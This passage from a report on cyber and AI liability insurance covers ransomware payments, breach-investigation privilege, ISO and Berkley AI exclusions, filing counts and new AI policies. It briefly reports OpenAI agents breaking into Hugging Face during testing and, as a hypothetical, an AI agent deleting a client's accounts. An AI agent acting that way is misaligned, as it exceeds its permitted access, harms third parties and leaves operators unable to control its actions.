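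In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to separate cause from effect using a mandatory official survey of Israeli firms from 2020–21. In the raw data, firms with more protections had more attacks, partly because many firms improve their security after an attack. The researchers therefore compared firms that knew about guidance Israel's cyber authority had issued in 2017. Of these 993 firms, 384 said they had fully implemented the guidance. Those 384 had probably become more careful well before the attacks in the survey, so comparing them with the other 609 gives a better estimate of the protections' effect.

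On this comparison, protections do reduce attacks. Adopting six basic measures, including two-factor authentication, up-to-date software and a strong password policy, cut the chance of an incident in a year from 80% to 42% for the firms most at risk. These firms were large, sold online and used cloud services.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Firms that had implemented the guidance used 15.8 of the survey's 20 protections on average, compared with 14.7 at the other firms, and 42% of them had an incident, compared with 49%. Under this method, before adjusting for other differences between the firms, the seven-point gap is attributed to about one extra protection. If the firms that followed the guidance also had more attentive managers, part of the gap is due to those managers.

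The survey also counted failed attacks that security staff had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the affected firms reported any harm. Halving incidents would therefore not necessarily halve losses. Even so, the study gives good reason to think an insurer could prevent attacks by getting firms to adopt basic protections.

### Ransom payments and missing records

Cyber insurance may also have encouraged attacks. In *The Case for Banning (and Mandating) Ransomware Insurance*, Logue and Shniderman (2021) explain that paying the ransom often costs far less than restoring systems and covering lost income, so an insurer liable for all of these has a reason to favour paying the ransom. If the Lansing utility's $25,000 payment reduced its other costs by even $120,000, or 5% of the eventual bill, it was a good deal for the utility and any insurer it had. But the payment also rewarded the attackers,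 which harms the firms they attack next.

Attackers who have broken into a network can sometimes find the victim's insurance certificate and use it to set their ransom demand. In theory, insurance could also lower demands, because a firm whose insurer pays for lost income can hold out longer, and attackers who know this may ask for less. MacColl and colleagues considered ransomware the industry's most pressing problem and recommended that insurers require customers to notify the UK authorities before paying a ransom.

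Insurers' help after a breach has another drawback. A company that reports a breach usually speaks first to a law firm from the insurer's approved list, and the lawyer then guides the choice of technical investigators. One reason to put a lawyer in charge is legal privilege, which lets a client keep confidential legal advice out of court. If the company's customers sue over stolen data, a written report that it had ignored a known flaw would be powerful evidence against it. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, whose work Talesh cites, found that the effort to preserve privilege keeps investigators from recording their findings.

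Suppose attackers enter a retailer's network through a server that its staff forgot to update. If the investigator explains the breach only to the lawyer, and only by phone, the retailer's own engineers may not learn what else they need to fix. Its insurer may record the cost of the claim but not the cause, and so cannot tell whether to charge more to firms that are slow to update. The secrecy may not even achieve its purpose, because a consultant told Talesh that privilege probably does not protect technical facts about the breach, or a business decision such as whether to pay a ransom.

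Medical insurers have made much better use of this kind of information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how US malpractice insurers and anaesthetists responded to rising premiums in the 1970s by pooling confidential claims data and using them to develop safer practices. The project could not have worked if lawyers had kept the causes of patients' deaths out of the files. Doctors who adopted the practices paid 15–25% less for insurance, and the death rate among patients fell from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s. Many people regard the project as a major cause of that fall.

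Insurers' help after a breach does seem to reduce its cost. All nine underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed thought so, and Talesh found that customers regularly used these services but ignored the preventive ones. Some of the saving comes from restoring systems faster, which is a real reduction in loss. Some comes from reducing the firm's liability to the people whose data it lost. Those people are no better off, and may be worse off, if a lawyer helps the firm avoid paying them.

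### Whether insurers only limit the harm they cause

Abraham and Schwarcz, whom Talesh cites on the limits of regulation by insurance, argue that insurers rarely do more than limit the carelessness that insurance itself created. In their view, a discount for good security only limits that carelessness, so it is misleading to call it regulation or loss prevention.

The large elevator firm fits this argument because it would have hired an engineer if it had been uninsured. A discount that persuades it to hire one therefore makes its passengers no safer than if it had never bought a policy.

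Woods and Moore argue that a firm usually gains more from good security than its insurer does, because cyber policies cover only part of the loss. A rational firm would therefore already have bought any protection that was clearly worth the money. They think insurers might still improve on what firms choose for themselves, because one firm's security also protects others. For instance, a supplier with good security is less likely to pass malware to its customers, so an insurer that covers both has a reason to pay for the supplier's security. None of their nine interviewees mentioned this idea.

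Insurers' demands for MFA are the best counterexample from cyber insurance. Many firms without MFA had little or no insurance, so carelessness caused by insurance cannot fully explain why they lacked MFA. Some had probably underestimated the risk or never considered it. If an insurer made such a firm install MFA, the firm would have been more secure than if it had never applied for a policy. This probably happened at many firms between 2020 and 2022, but there is no good comparison to show whether it outweighed the effect of ransom payments or of insured firms becoming less careful about security.

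Baker and Shortland give a more favourable account of insurers. Talesh summarises their 25 interviews with people who knew the kidnap, ransomware and cyber insurance markets. Kidnap insurers in Europe concentrated on containing extortion, while liability insurers in the United States concentrated on reducing liability rather than crime. Professional kidnap negotiators bargain the ransom down slowly to make the crime less profitable. Cyber insurers were in more of a hurry, because each day of lost business could cost more than the ransom.

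On this account, insurers exist to help firms do business, and it is a mistake to judge them only by the attacks they prevent. They can also help by arranging experts and getting a factory running again within days. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks insurers only pay claims. But on the same account, insurers mostly left prevention to their customers, which gives little reason to hope that moving cover into cyber policies would prevent attacks.

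Baker and Shortland also think insurers need help from governments. *The Government Behind Insurance Governance* (2022) examines six cases and identifies three kinds of help: regulating risky activities, investing in risk reduction and sharing losses. For example, a cyber insurer can ask a hospital to install multi-factor authentication, but it relies on the police to arrest a gang that attacks the hospital.

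### Whether the exclusions deserve any credit

The property exclusions and the new security demands arrived at nearly the same time, but a longer timeline suggests that neither caused the other.

| Period | Exclusions in other policies | What cyber insurers required |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | US liability insurers excluded data, then personal information | Little |
| 2015–2019 | Property exclusions spread after NotPetya | Little |
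| 2020–2022 | Lloyd's deadlines for clear wording took effect | MFA, backups and endpoint detection, after heavy ransomware losses |
| From mid-2022 | Most exclusions stayed in place | MFA still common, though prices were falling |

US liability insurers had excluded most data losses for years without any noticeable effect on what cyber insurers asked of firms. Large ransomware losses quickly led the insurers paying cyber claims to demand more. A property insurer that had just excluded cyber losses had less reason than before to ask whether a factory tested its backups.

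Even if property insurers had never changed their policies, ransomware would probably have led cyber insurers to make similar demands, because they would have had much the same losses and the same reason to refuse firms without multi-factor authentication. Without ransomware, the exclusions would mostly have sent more customers to cyber insurers, which still competed by asking fewer questions.

Exclusions may have improved firms' security indirectly by giving them a reason to buy separate cyber policies, the number of which rose quickly in the same years. Woods and Moore point out that separate policies concentrate expertise. An underwriter who handles only cyber risk can ask better questions than one who must also assess sprinklers and flood defences. But Woods and Moore also suggest that leaving cyber cover in ordinary policies might lead firms to manage hacking alongside fire and other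 familiar risks, and to spend more on preventing it.

Exclusions may also have given firms more reason to install the security measures that cyber insurers demanded. In 2018, a manufacturer that could not get a cyber policy might still have hoped that its property insurer would pay for losses from an attack. By 2021, it often had no such hope. This explanation is plausible, but there seems to be no direct evidence for it.

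The indirect effect could easily be small. In a hypothetical group of 100 mid-sized firms that lose their silent cover, 45 already have a cyber policy, which fits Swiss Re's estimate that 40–50% of mid-sized firms have cyber insurance. The other numbers in this example are invented. Ten more firms buy a policy because of the exclusion, and four of those have to install MFA to qualify. The remaining 45 go without cover. Some of them may take more care because they now bear the whole loss, but only if they notice the exclusion. The actual effect depends on how many firms bought a policy because of an exclusion and how many of those improved their security to get it, and nobody seems to have counted either.

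### After prices fell

Cyber insurance prices have been falling since mid-2022, which gives insurers a reason to relax their security demands, but they do not seem to have dropped them. In 2023, Marsh McLennan still described its 12 protections as a minimum requirement for cover. Trout and colleagues, who include staff of several insurers and brokers, listed MFA among the industry's agreed minimum protections in 2026. These sources are some evidence that insurers still make such demands, although neither measures how often insurers enforce them.

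The MFA requirement may have survived partly because it no longer drives away many customers. If 90% of applicants already have MFA, requiring it turns away only a few, but it also changes the behaviour of only a few. New requirements would be a harder test of insurers' influence. Insurers could require MFA that resists phishing, or insist that customers fix serious flaws within a week, which fewer than a quarter of firms in Marsh McLennan's data aimed to do. Any insurer that imposed such requirements alone would risk losing business.

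Insurers may still struggle to check what applicants tell them. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) describes underwriting as based largely on a firm's industry, size, revenue and answers to security questions. Many firms cannot accurately answer one common question, how much they spend on IT security each year, because their budgets do not separate security from other IT costs. The description draws on studies from 2019 to 2023, so it may understate the use of newer tools such as network scans.

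Trout and colleagues think that competition in a soft market weakens insurers' demands and makes the next rise in losses worse. They argue that pressure from reinsurers and oversight bodies could have spread multi-factor authentication (MFA) much earlier and lessened the ransomware surge. A reinsurer is well placed to apply that pressure because it often backs several competing insurers. If it required all of them to insist on MFA, a customer could not avoid the demand by switching among them.

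## What the AI exclusions say and how widely they apply

A new exclusion affects a firm only if it is in the firm's policy and applies to a loss the policy would otherwise have covered. By mid-2026, US insurers had AI exclusions ready for most kinds of business liability insurance, but it is much less clear how many policies contained one. Some common AI losses were not covered even before these exclusions.

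### ISO's three general liability forms

ISO published its AI exclusions in July 2025, and insurers could use them from January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the three forms for general liability, all of which are optional. CG 40 47 is the broadest. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and the wrongs named in Coverage B, such as defamation, if they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for the named wrongs. CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and damage arising out of generative AI from a separate policy that some firms buy for their products and finished work. An ordinary general liability policy also covers finished work, and CG 40 47 is the form that excludes such injury and damage there. Exclusion numbers traditionally began with 21, but these don't, so a broker who looks only for the old numbers would miss them.

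The forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code. Verisk, ISO's parent company, took the definition from government sources and the NAIC, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. The definition clearly covers ChatGPT, and the word "responses" could extend it to software that few people would call generative.

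*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes an AI vision system on a production line. If someone calibrates it badly, it can pass a whole run of defective parts before anyone notices, and thousands of identical claims may follow. The system has learned from data, and an insurer could call its pass or fail marks responses. The manufacturer could reply that a pass mark is not what people mean by generative AI, and courts usually read exclusions narrowly. The elevator company's repair system would raise the same dispute.

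The phrase "arising out of" may matter even more than the definition. Many US courts require only a loose causal link for this phrase, so AI would not have to be the main cause of the injury. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, quotes the head of research at Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, as warning that the exclusion could apply when a contractor used AI for only one estimate on a job.

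The forms also don't specify whose use of AI triggers the exclusion. A new assault exclusion that ISO released in the same batch specifies that it applies to assaults by anyone and to negligence in hiring, training or supervising the attacker. The operative part of the AI exclusion is a single sentence without this detail. Suppose a hardware shop sells a ladder with safety instructions that the manufacturer had a chatbot write. If a customer follows a wrong instruction and falls, the shop's insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, even though nobody at the shop used it.

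The new forms may help a firm claim for AI losses if its own policy has no AI exclusion. PropertyCasualty360 says the forms clarify that general liability was never meant to cover generative AI, but adds that attaching one will generally reduce cover, because nothing excluded AI before. A policyholder's lawyer would quote the second statement. An insurer that could have added an AI exclusion but didn't may also face the criticism that the trial judge made of Merck's insurers.

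### Berkley's broader exclusion

National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, wrote its own exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies, the last of which protect people who run employee benefit plans. The exclusion removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) says this includes a firm's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI, and its own AI policies and procedures. If shareholders sued directors for approving a reckless AI policy, the directors would have no cover.

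Berkley defines AI more broadly than ISO does. Its definition includes machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate output, and a statistical model might qualify (Reuters, 2025). A bank's credit-scoring formula could therefore count as AI even if the bank has used it since the 1990s.

The word "alleged" also matters, because a US liability insurer usually has to pay for a defence whenever the complaint describes something the policy might cover, even if the accusation is false. Under Berkley's wording, a false accusation that a firm used AI might end that duty. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a plaintiff would only have to assert that AI was involved. But plaintiffs usually want the defendant to be insured, so their lawyers may learn to leave AI out of the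 complaint.

### Three losses under the new wording

Three losses show how much depends on the type of policy. In the first, a contractor asks an AI tool how many brackets a storage platform in a shop needs. The answer is too low, the foreman orders that number, and months later the platform collapses and injures a customer. In the second, an airline's chatbot makes the same false promise about a refund that Air Canada's chatbot made. In the third, a bookkeeping firm lets an AI agent, a system that can act on its own, tidy up a client's files, and the agent deletes the client's accounts.

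| Loss | General liability, silent on AI | General liability with CG 40 47 | Professional liability, silent on AI | Professional liability with Berkley's exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's AI estimate leads to an injury | Covered | Probably excluded | Sometimes covered | Excluded |
| Chatbot's false refund promise | Outside the policy | Outside the policy | Sometimes covered | Excluded |
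| Agent deletes a client's data | Outside the policy | Outside the policy | Often covered | Excluded |

CG 40 47 changes the outcome only for the contractor. The insurer would argue that the platform would have had enough brackets without the AI's answer. The contractor would argue that the injury arose from the foreman's failure to check the number, which is the kind of carelessness liability insurance is meant to cover. An injury can arise out of both, so the insurer would probably win in a state that requires only a loose link between the AI and the injury. Its case would be weaker if the foreman had worked out the number by hand and made the same mistake, and hopeless if the AI had only written the letter that went with the quote. These disputes could be frequent, because 24% of contractors in an industry survey cited by Rosanes used AI for cost estimating, more than for any other purpose.

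The refund promise falls outside general liability insurance, as Air Canada's did, so only an errors and omissions (E&O) exclusion like Berkley's could change the outcome. A chatbot that only follows a script, as Air Canada's may have, is probably not AI under either definition.

If the chatbot had defamed someone, Coverage B would have applied, but either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would remove that cover, including cover for lawyers' fees. Insurance Insider describes *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a man sued over ChatGPT output that accused him of embezzlement and a Georgia court ruled in OpenAI's favour. A small firm that won a similar case would still have to pay for its own defence if its policy contained one of these exclusions.

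General liability insurance doesn't cover the deleted accounts because ISO stopped treating data as property in 2001. The bookkeeping firm's E&O policy is the most likely to pay, unless it contains an exclusion like Berkley's. The firm's cyber policy is less certain to pay, since the agent had permission to use the files and nobody broke in. CSIS reports advice, based on input from about 700 chief information security officers, to check how cyber and technology E&O policies define a "user". If a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, the insurer might refuse to pay for what an agent did.

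An AI exclusion in a general liability policy could matter if the deletion led to an injury, for instance after the agent erased a clinic's allergy records. CG 40 47 lacks the exception for physical injury in CG 21 06, ISO's older data exclusion. But the insurer would have to show that the agent counts as generative AI.

ISO's definition may cover AI agents, although a senior UK underwriter told Insurance Insider that the US forms do not deal with them effectively. The definition depends on what a system can create, and most current agents run on language models that write text and code, so an agent could fit it even if the harm came from deleting something. Some insurers have avoided the question by naming autonomous agents in their own definitions. According to CSIS, ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI. Until those are in use, a policyholder can argue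 that ISO would not need a new form if the old one already applied to agents.

Most of the AI exclusions in a table that CSIS reproduces probably reflect old boundaries between policies, rather than recent decisions by insurers to exclude AI. The table, from an insurance think tank called the Geneva Association, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of policy and lists 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. CSIS presents it as a picture of insurers' retreat from AI, but it dates from October 2025, before ISO's forms took effect, and no firm expects all eight policies to pay for the same loss. A discrimination claim over a hiring tool, for example, belongs under employment practices insurance, where the table shows cover as available.

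No court appears to have ruled on any of these AI exclusions. In July 2026, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that there was still no leading case and that she expected the first disputes to involve E&O and D&O policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that a very broad exclusion could make some firms' cover illusory by taking away nearly everything the policy promised. A court might refuse for that reason to enforce Berkley's exclusion against a software company that used AI in every product, though the company could have read the exclusion before buying the policy.

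### How many policies contain an exclusion

An insurer normally has to file an exclusion with the state, and the state has to approve it or let it pass. After the start date arrives, an underwriter has to attach the exclusion to a customer's policy before it can affect that customer. Nearly all the published figures concern the steps before an underwriter attaches it.

Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, across 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025. About 97% were for types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly carry. The total averages about 82 per state, so a fairly small number of insurers filing nearly everywhere could account for it. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed in 2026. Seven insurers made over 60% of the AI filings between January and late April, according to Big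 "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, which summarises data from the filings analyst Insuraviews. These counts largely miss surplus-lines insurers, which generally don't have to file their forms. Some of them were already excluding AI in 2025.

The best-known figure comes from The Information, a technology news site, which reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. PYMNTS describes the figure as covering requests by three insurers, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Insuraviews found an approval rate of just over 41% for AI exclusions and a disapproval rate below 1%.

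These two figures may not conflict. The other 58% or so of the filings in Insuraviews' data were presumably still pending, or were in states where an insurer can use a form if the regulator does not object in time. Regulators had approved about 98% of the filings they had decided. Their reasons for refusals included overly broad wording, a poor or missing definition of generative AI, and conflicts with new state AI laws. An Insuraviews presenter said that regulators seemed to see the exclusions as ordinary risk management, and that new kinds of exclusion usually meet much more resistance.

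Of the 4,078 records, 2,369 (58%) were already in force, meaning the insurer was free to use the form in that state. Rosanes (2026) relies on this count in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, but the headline describes filings as policies. One filing in Ohio might lead to 50,000 policies with the exclusion, or to none.

Hardly anyone seems to have counted how many policies carry the exclusions. *What construction companies should know*, from the large broker Gallagher, reports that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on general liability policies. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them, so outsiders' estimates deserve little confidence. The co-founder of Testudo, who stood to gain from wide adoption because his company sells AI insurance, had predicted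 in 2025 that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately.

Many insurers are probably holding the forms in reserve. Several sources told Insurance Insider in June 2026 that they did not often see the exclusions used in the United States, and some said this was because insurers did not want to cut cover while competing for customers in a soft market. According to CSIS, AIG obtained the option to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to do so.

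Chubb had also filed to exclude AI, but in October its chief executive, Evan Greenberg, still spoke of exclusions as something that might eventually happen. Hemenway (2026), in *Chubb CEO Greenberg*, reports that he could imagine a mixture of clearer wording, exclusions and separate AI cover. His comments suggest that Chubb had not yet attached the exclusion to most of its policies.

Filing early makes sense even for an insurer that expects to wait before using an exclusion, because approval can take months and differs from state to state. With a form already in force, the insurer can respond quickly to a large AI claim, or attach the exclusion only to customers that look risky. Big "I" calls these forms a "back-pocket tool". On this evidence, probably only a minority of US general liability policies contained an AI exclusion in late 2026, but that could change within about a year because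 most business policies renew annually.

The exclusions may be reaching large losses first. About 40% of the AI exclusions in Insuraviews' data were for excess and umbrella policies, which provide cover above a firm's main policy. Suppose the contractor has $1 million of general liability cover that is silent on AI, and a $5 million umbrella policy with an AI exclusion. If the injured shopper wins $3 million, the first insurer pays $1 million and the contractor owes the other $2 million. The exclusion works like a low limit that applies only to AI. It gives a contractor with $2 million of assets a strong reason to check the AI's numbers, but one with $200,000 has much less reason to, and the shopper would recover at most $1.2 million.

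### London's approach, and the missing order

Nobody had yet asked the Lloyd's Market Association for an AI exclusion when its head of technical underwriting told Insurance Insider in June 2026 that appetite was growing for wording that spelled out AI cover. By October, some UK insurers were adding express AI cover to several major types of commercial policy, while US insurers still concentrated on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

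The difference has several possible explanations. US insurers get standard exclusions from ISO and have an incentive to start the approval process early. Lloyd's insurers already have to state their position on cyber, so doing the same for AI may come naturally. London's property insurers may also see less need for an AI exclusion, since their cyber clauses already exclude many software errors. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, if most US insurers never use the exclusions they have filed.

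As of early December 2026, no supervisor appears to have ordered insurers to either exclude or affirm AI cover, as Lloyd's did with cyber. The model bulletin on AI that the NAIC adopted in December 2023 and a proposal that Connecticut's regulator made in December 2026 both concern insurers' own use of AI. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that insurers would have to keep testing such systems and be able to halt unauthorised actions by them. Neither measure would require insurers to state in their policies whether they cover customers' AI losses.

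There also does not seem to be a prominent proposal to order insurers to either exclude or affirm AI coverage. CSIS comes closest, recommending that the NAIC convene federal and state officials before insurers' current exclusions become entrenched in a second generation of forms. State regulators could act without a new law, because they already review admitted insurers' forms and could refuse any liability policy that doesn't mention AI, but they have little control over the wording of surplus-lines policies.

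An order would probably make it easier for insurers to exclude AI, as the Lloyd's deadlines did with cyber. If most US liability insurers chose exclusion, as property insurers seem to have done, many small firms would lose cover at once, and some would not notice.

Insurers might equally well affirm cover in one sentence, such as "This policy applies whether or not AI contributed to the loss." The cover would no longer be silent and the contractor would know that it applied, but the insurer might charge the same premium and never ask how the contractor uses AI, leaving the contractor's reasons to take care unchanged. For safety, the more useful part of the UK's cyber rules may be the requirement that insurers estimate their exposure and show the results to their boards. To estimate AI exposure well, an insurer has to learn something about its customers' AI.

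The exclusions have also arrived without an event like NotPetya. In October 2026, John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, said there had been very few AI claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lawsuits involving AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Gallagher, though from a small base. Most concern issues such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, and few of these would fall under the injury and damage cover that CG 40 47 removes.

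In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. The incident alarmed insurers, but CSIS judges that it and similar incidents that summer did no substantial harm. Insurance Insider's sources expect AI losses to build up gradually across many kinds of policy. Slowly rising claims give each insurer less reason to act before its rivals do.

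### Why AI is harder to separate than an attack

Investigators can usually identify and date a cyber attack, but AI output often becomes part of a firm's work. Suppose an architect asks a chatbot for a fire-safety layout, changes half of it, and has a colleague review the result. If an exit is too narrow, nobody may be able to tell whether the mistake came from the chatbot, the architect or the reviewer. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said that it will be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the other causes of many familiar losses. As a broker, Marsh would rather its clients kept broad cover, but the architect's case suggests he is largely right.

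AI differs from cyber partly in degree. An executive at the technology company DXC told Insurance Insider that insurers could isolate cyber risk. But a furnace that overheats because of a bug can raise the same questions about cause as the architect's exit. Still, a factory usually knows that a computer system controls its furnace, while a firm may not know that an employee asked a chatbot for help.

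An insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, so a firm whose policy has an AI exclusion is better off if it has no record of what its employees asked a chatbot. This could discourage firms from keeping the logs needed to find out why an accident happened. A similar problem has occurred in cyber insurance, where lawyers have kept investigators from writing down the causes of a breach.

The exclusions also depend on whether AI was involved, regardless of how carefully the firm used it or whether it made the work safer. Suppose a contractor who estimates by hand has a 1% chance each year of a mistake that injures someone and costs $1 million, and an AI tool would halve that chance. The policy covers mistakes made by hand, but if the exclusion applies to any mistake the tool makes, using it leaves the contractor with an expected uninsured loss of $5,000 a year. Unless the tool saves more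 than that in staff time, the contractor is financially better off estimating by hand, even though that injures twice as many people. If the tool doubled the risk instead, the expected uninsured loss would be $20,000 a year, and the exclusion would rightly discourage its use.

An exclusion with an exception for careful use would work better. The presenters from Insuraviews expect insurers to start offering such exceptions, which would restore cover for AI use that a firm discloses and an insurer can audit. The contractor could keep its cover by telling the insurer about the tool and having an engineer check the tool's estimates. The insurer would have to decide which checks are good enough and find out whether the contractor carries them out.

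## Who would bear AI losses once they are excluded

A contractor whose general liability insurer has excluded AI losses can look for another insurer to cover them. If that fails, the contractor can try to recover a loss from the company that built the AI model. The contractor has to pay whatever it doesn't recover, and if it can't, the injured person bears the unpaid part of the loss.

### The new AI policies

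The oldest AI insurance product, Munich Re's aiSure, dates from 2018 and works more like a warranty than like liability insurance. According to CSIS, the insurer and its customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the AI system misses it. The customer is typically a firm that guarantees its AI's performance to its own buyers. If a vendor promises a bank that its mortgage-screening tool will misjudge at most 2% of applications, and it misjudges 5%, the bank can collect without suing anyone.

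Most newer policies cover lawsuits and other claims. Armilla, an agency that sells policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, offers up to $25 million of cover for poor performance, regulatory violations and hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact). In January 2026, Testudo began selling cover for lawsuits against medium-sized and large firms that use generative AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, apparently the highest limit in this market. It requires customers to pass an audit against its own standard for AI agents, with outside tests every quarter.

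Other insurers have added AI cover to policies they already sold. CFC wrote express AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026. In September it added AI cover to its intellectual property policy, according to McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*. An endorsement that AXA XL introduced in 2024 covers only firms that develop or run their own generative models, so it would not cover a law firm that uses ChatGPT. An insurer can ask a company that controls its model how the model was trained and tested, but the law firm would not know.

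Firms that use other companies' models had more choice of AI cover by the end of 2026. In November, Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reported that Cowbell had announced a separate policy for US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the policy as aimed at losses that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out. On December 2, the cyber insurer Coalition introduced endorsements that affirm and expand its AI cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026).

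Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. It had just raised $10 million, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). That would pay a fifth of one claim at AIUC's top limit, so Harbor would need other insurers' capital to cover large companies.

The insurers do not appear to have published how many AI policies they have sold or what they charge, so it is hard to say how many firms have bought one. Trout and colleagues want regulators to collect these figures, as the NAIC does for cyber. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to sell underwriters evidence about AI risk, said in November 2026 that most companies had not bought AI policies (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

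A survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, suggests strong demand for AI cover. Of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But buyers do not always pay what they say they would in a survey, and 10% of a $5,000 policy is only $500, which might not buy much AI cover. Many firms may also reasonably believe that their existing policies would pay for AI losses. Snape (2026), in *Does AI need its own insurance market?*, reports that dedicated AI policies are gaining ground but that much of the exposure still falls across cyber, professional, directors' and general liability insurance.

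### Whether cyber buyers had a better alternative

Rosanes writes that businesses could buy separate cyber policies when ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability insurance, but that no state-approved product replaces the AI cover insurers are now removing. If this is right, the cyber precedent is too optimistic a guide to AI, because firms that lose AI cover cannot replace it. The claim, which comes from Trades Coverage's review of insurance filings up to July 31, 2026, is partly true.

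The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, only a few years before ISO stopped treating data as property in 2001. The Geneva Association describes their protections as narrow and their limits as very low, so a firm that lost data cover in 2001 could replace only some of it. By the time ISO excluded stolen personal information in 2014, the market was much larger, and US insurers reported about 70,000 separate cyber policies the following year. The contrast with AI is therefore fair for the 2014 exclusions, but it overstates how much cyber cover was available after the earlier ones.

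Trades Coverage reported only that it had found no standalone policy from an admitted insurer that replaced the excluded AI cover for contractors. HSB, which belongs to Munich Re, had already introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. It covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, roughly the harms that ISO's broadest form excludes, and HSB advertises it as an answer to that form. Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses* reported that regulators had not yet approved it at launch. Jones, in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*, lists it as available in all US states, which suggests that regulators have since approved it.

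HSB sells its product only through other insurers, which add it to their own business policies. Because it is not a standalone policy, it does not contradict Trades Coverage. A contractor can buy it only if the contractor's insurer partners with HSB. Those insurers can approve limits up to $100,000 themselves, and presumably need HSB's agreement for more. If the shopper injured by the contractor's storage platform won $3 million, coverage with a $100,000 limit would pay about 3% of it.

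The contrast also applies a stricter test to AI than to cyber, since it includes any cyber policy but only AI policies from admitted insurers. If surplus-lines policies count, AI buyers had an alternative before the exclusions, because Armilla launched its policy in April 2025 and ISO published its exclusion forms that July. A large company that loses AI cover today probably has better options than one that lost data cover in 2001, but a small contractor may not, particularly if its broker has never sold an AI policy.

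### What insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to map this market. They listed 55 ways in which AI can cause a loss, mostly from catalogues that security researchers use, and compared them with 26 insurance products. The products were 14 AI policies or endorsements, six older types of policy such as cyber and D&O, and six exclusions. Three people independently judged whether each product affirmed cover for each threat, was silent on it, excluded it or took no public position. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious answer if they still disagreed.

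Of the 1,430 combinations, 969 had no public position. Of the other 461, 53% were classed as affirmed, 28% as silent and 20% as excluded. Eight products affirmatively covered hallucination, and nine affirmatively covered intellectual property infringement. None affirmatively covered shadow AI, meaning employees' use of AI tools without their employer's knowledge. No product covered the combined losses of many firms if a single model developer failed.

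The 53% measures what insurers publicly claim to cover, not the share of AI losses they would pay. The researchers mostly relied on insurers' public descriptions and counted hallucination as covered if a product page said it was. They warn that a study of actual policy wording would find much less cover. An insurer could advertise hallucination cover on its website but exclude bodily injury in the policy, or limit hallucination claims to a small part of the total limit.

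The percentage also depends on which products the researchers chose. More than half of the 26 were AI products, which helps explain why about half of the positions were affirmative. Adding another 20 insurers' exclusions would have lowered the share without changing any firm's cover. The study gives a specialist policy with a handful of customers the same weight as an exclusion that might apply to thousands of firms. It also treats ISO's general liability forms cautiously, as excluding only three of the 55 threats, although a court could read their wording much more broadly.

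A companion paper compared the same list with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products affirmed cover for model drift, in which an AI system becomes less accurate as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three affirmed cover for deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. News reports probably miss drift because a slow decline in accuracy is not very newsworthy, but the comparison still suggests that insurers' choices do not follow the incidents closely. Drift is easy to insure because an insurer can agree on an error rate for, say, a mortgage tool.

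### What developers' contracts leave to their customers

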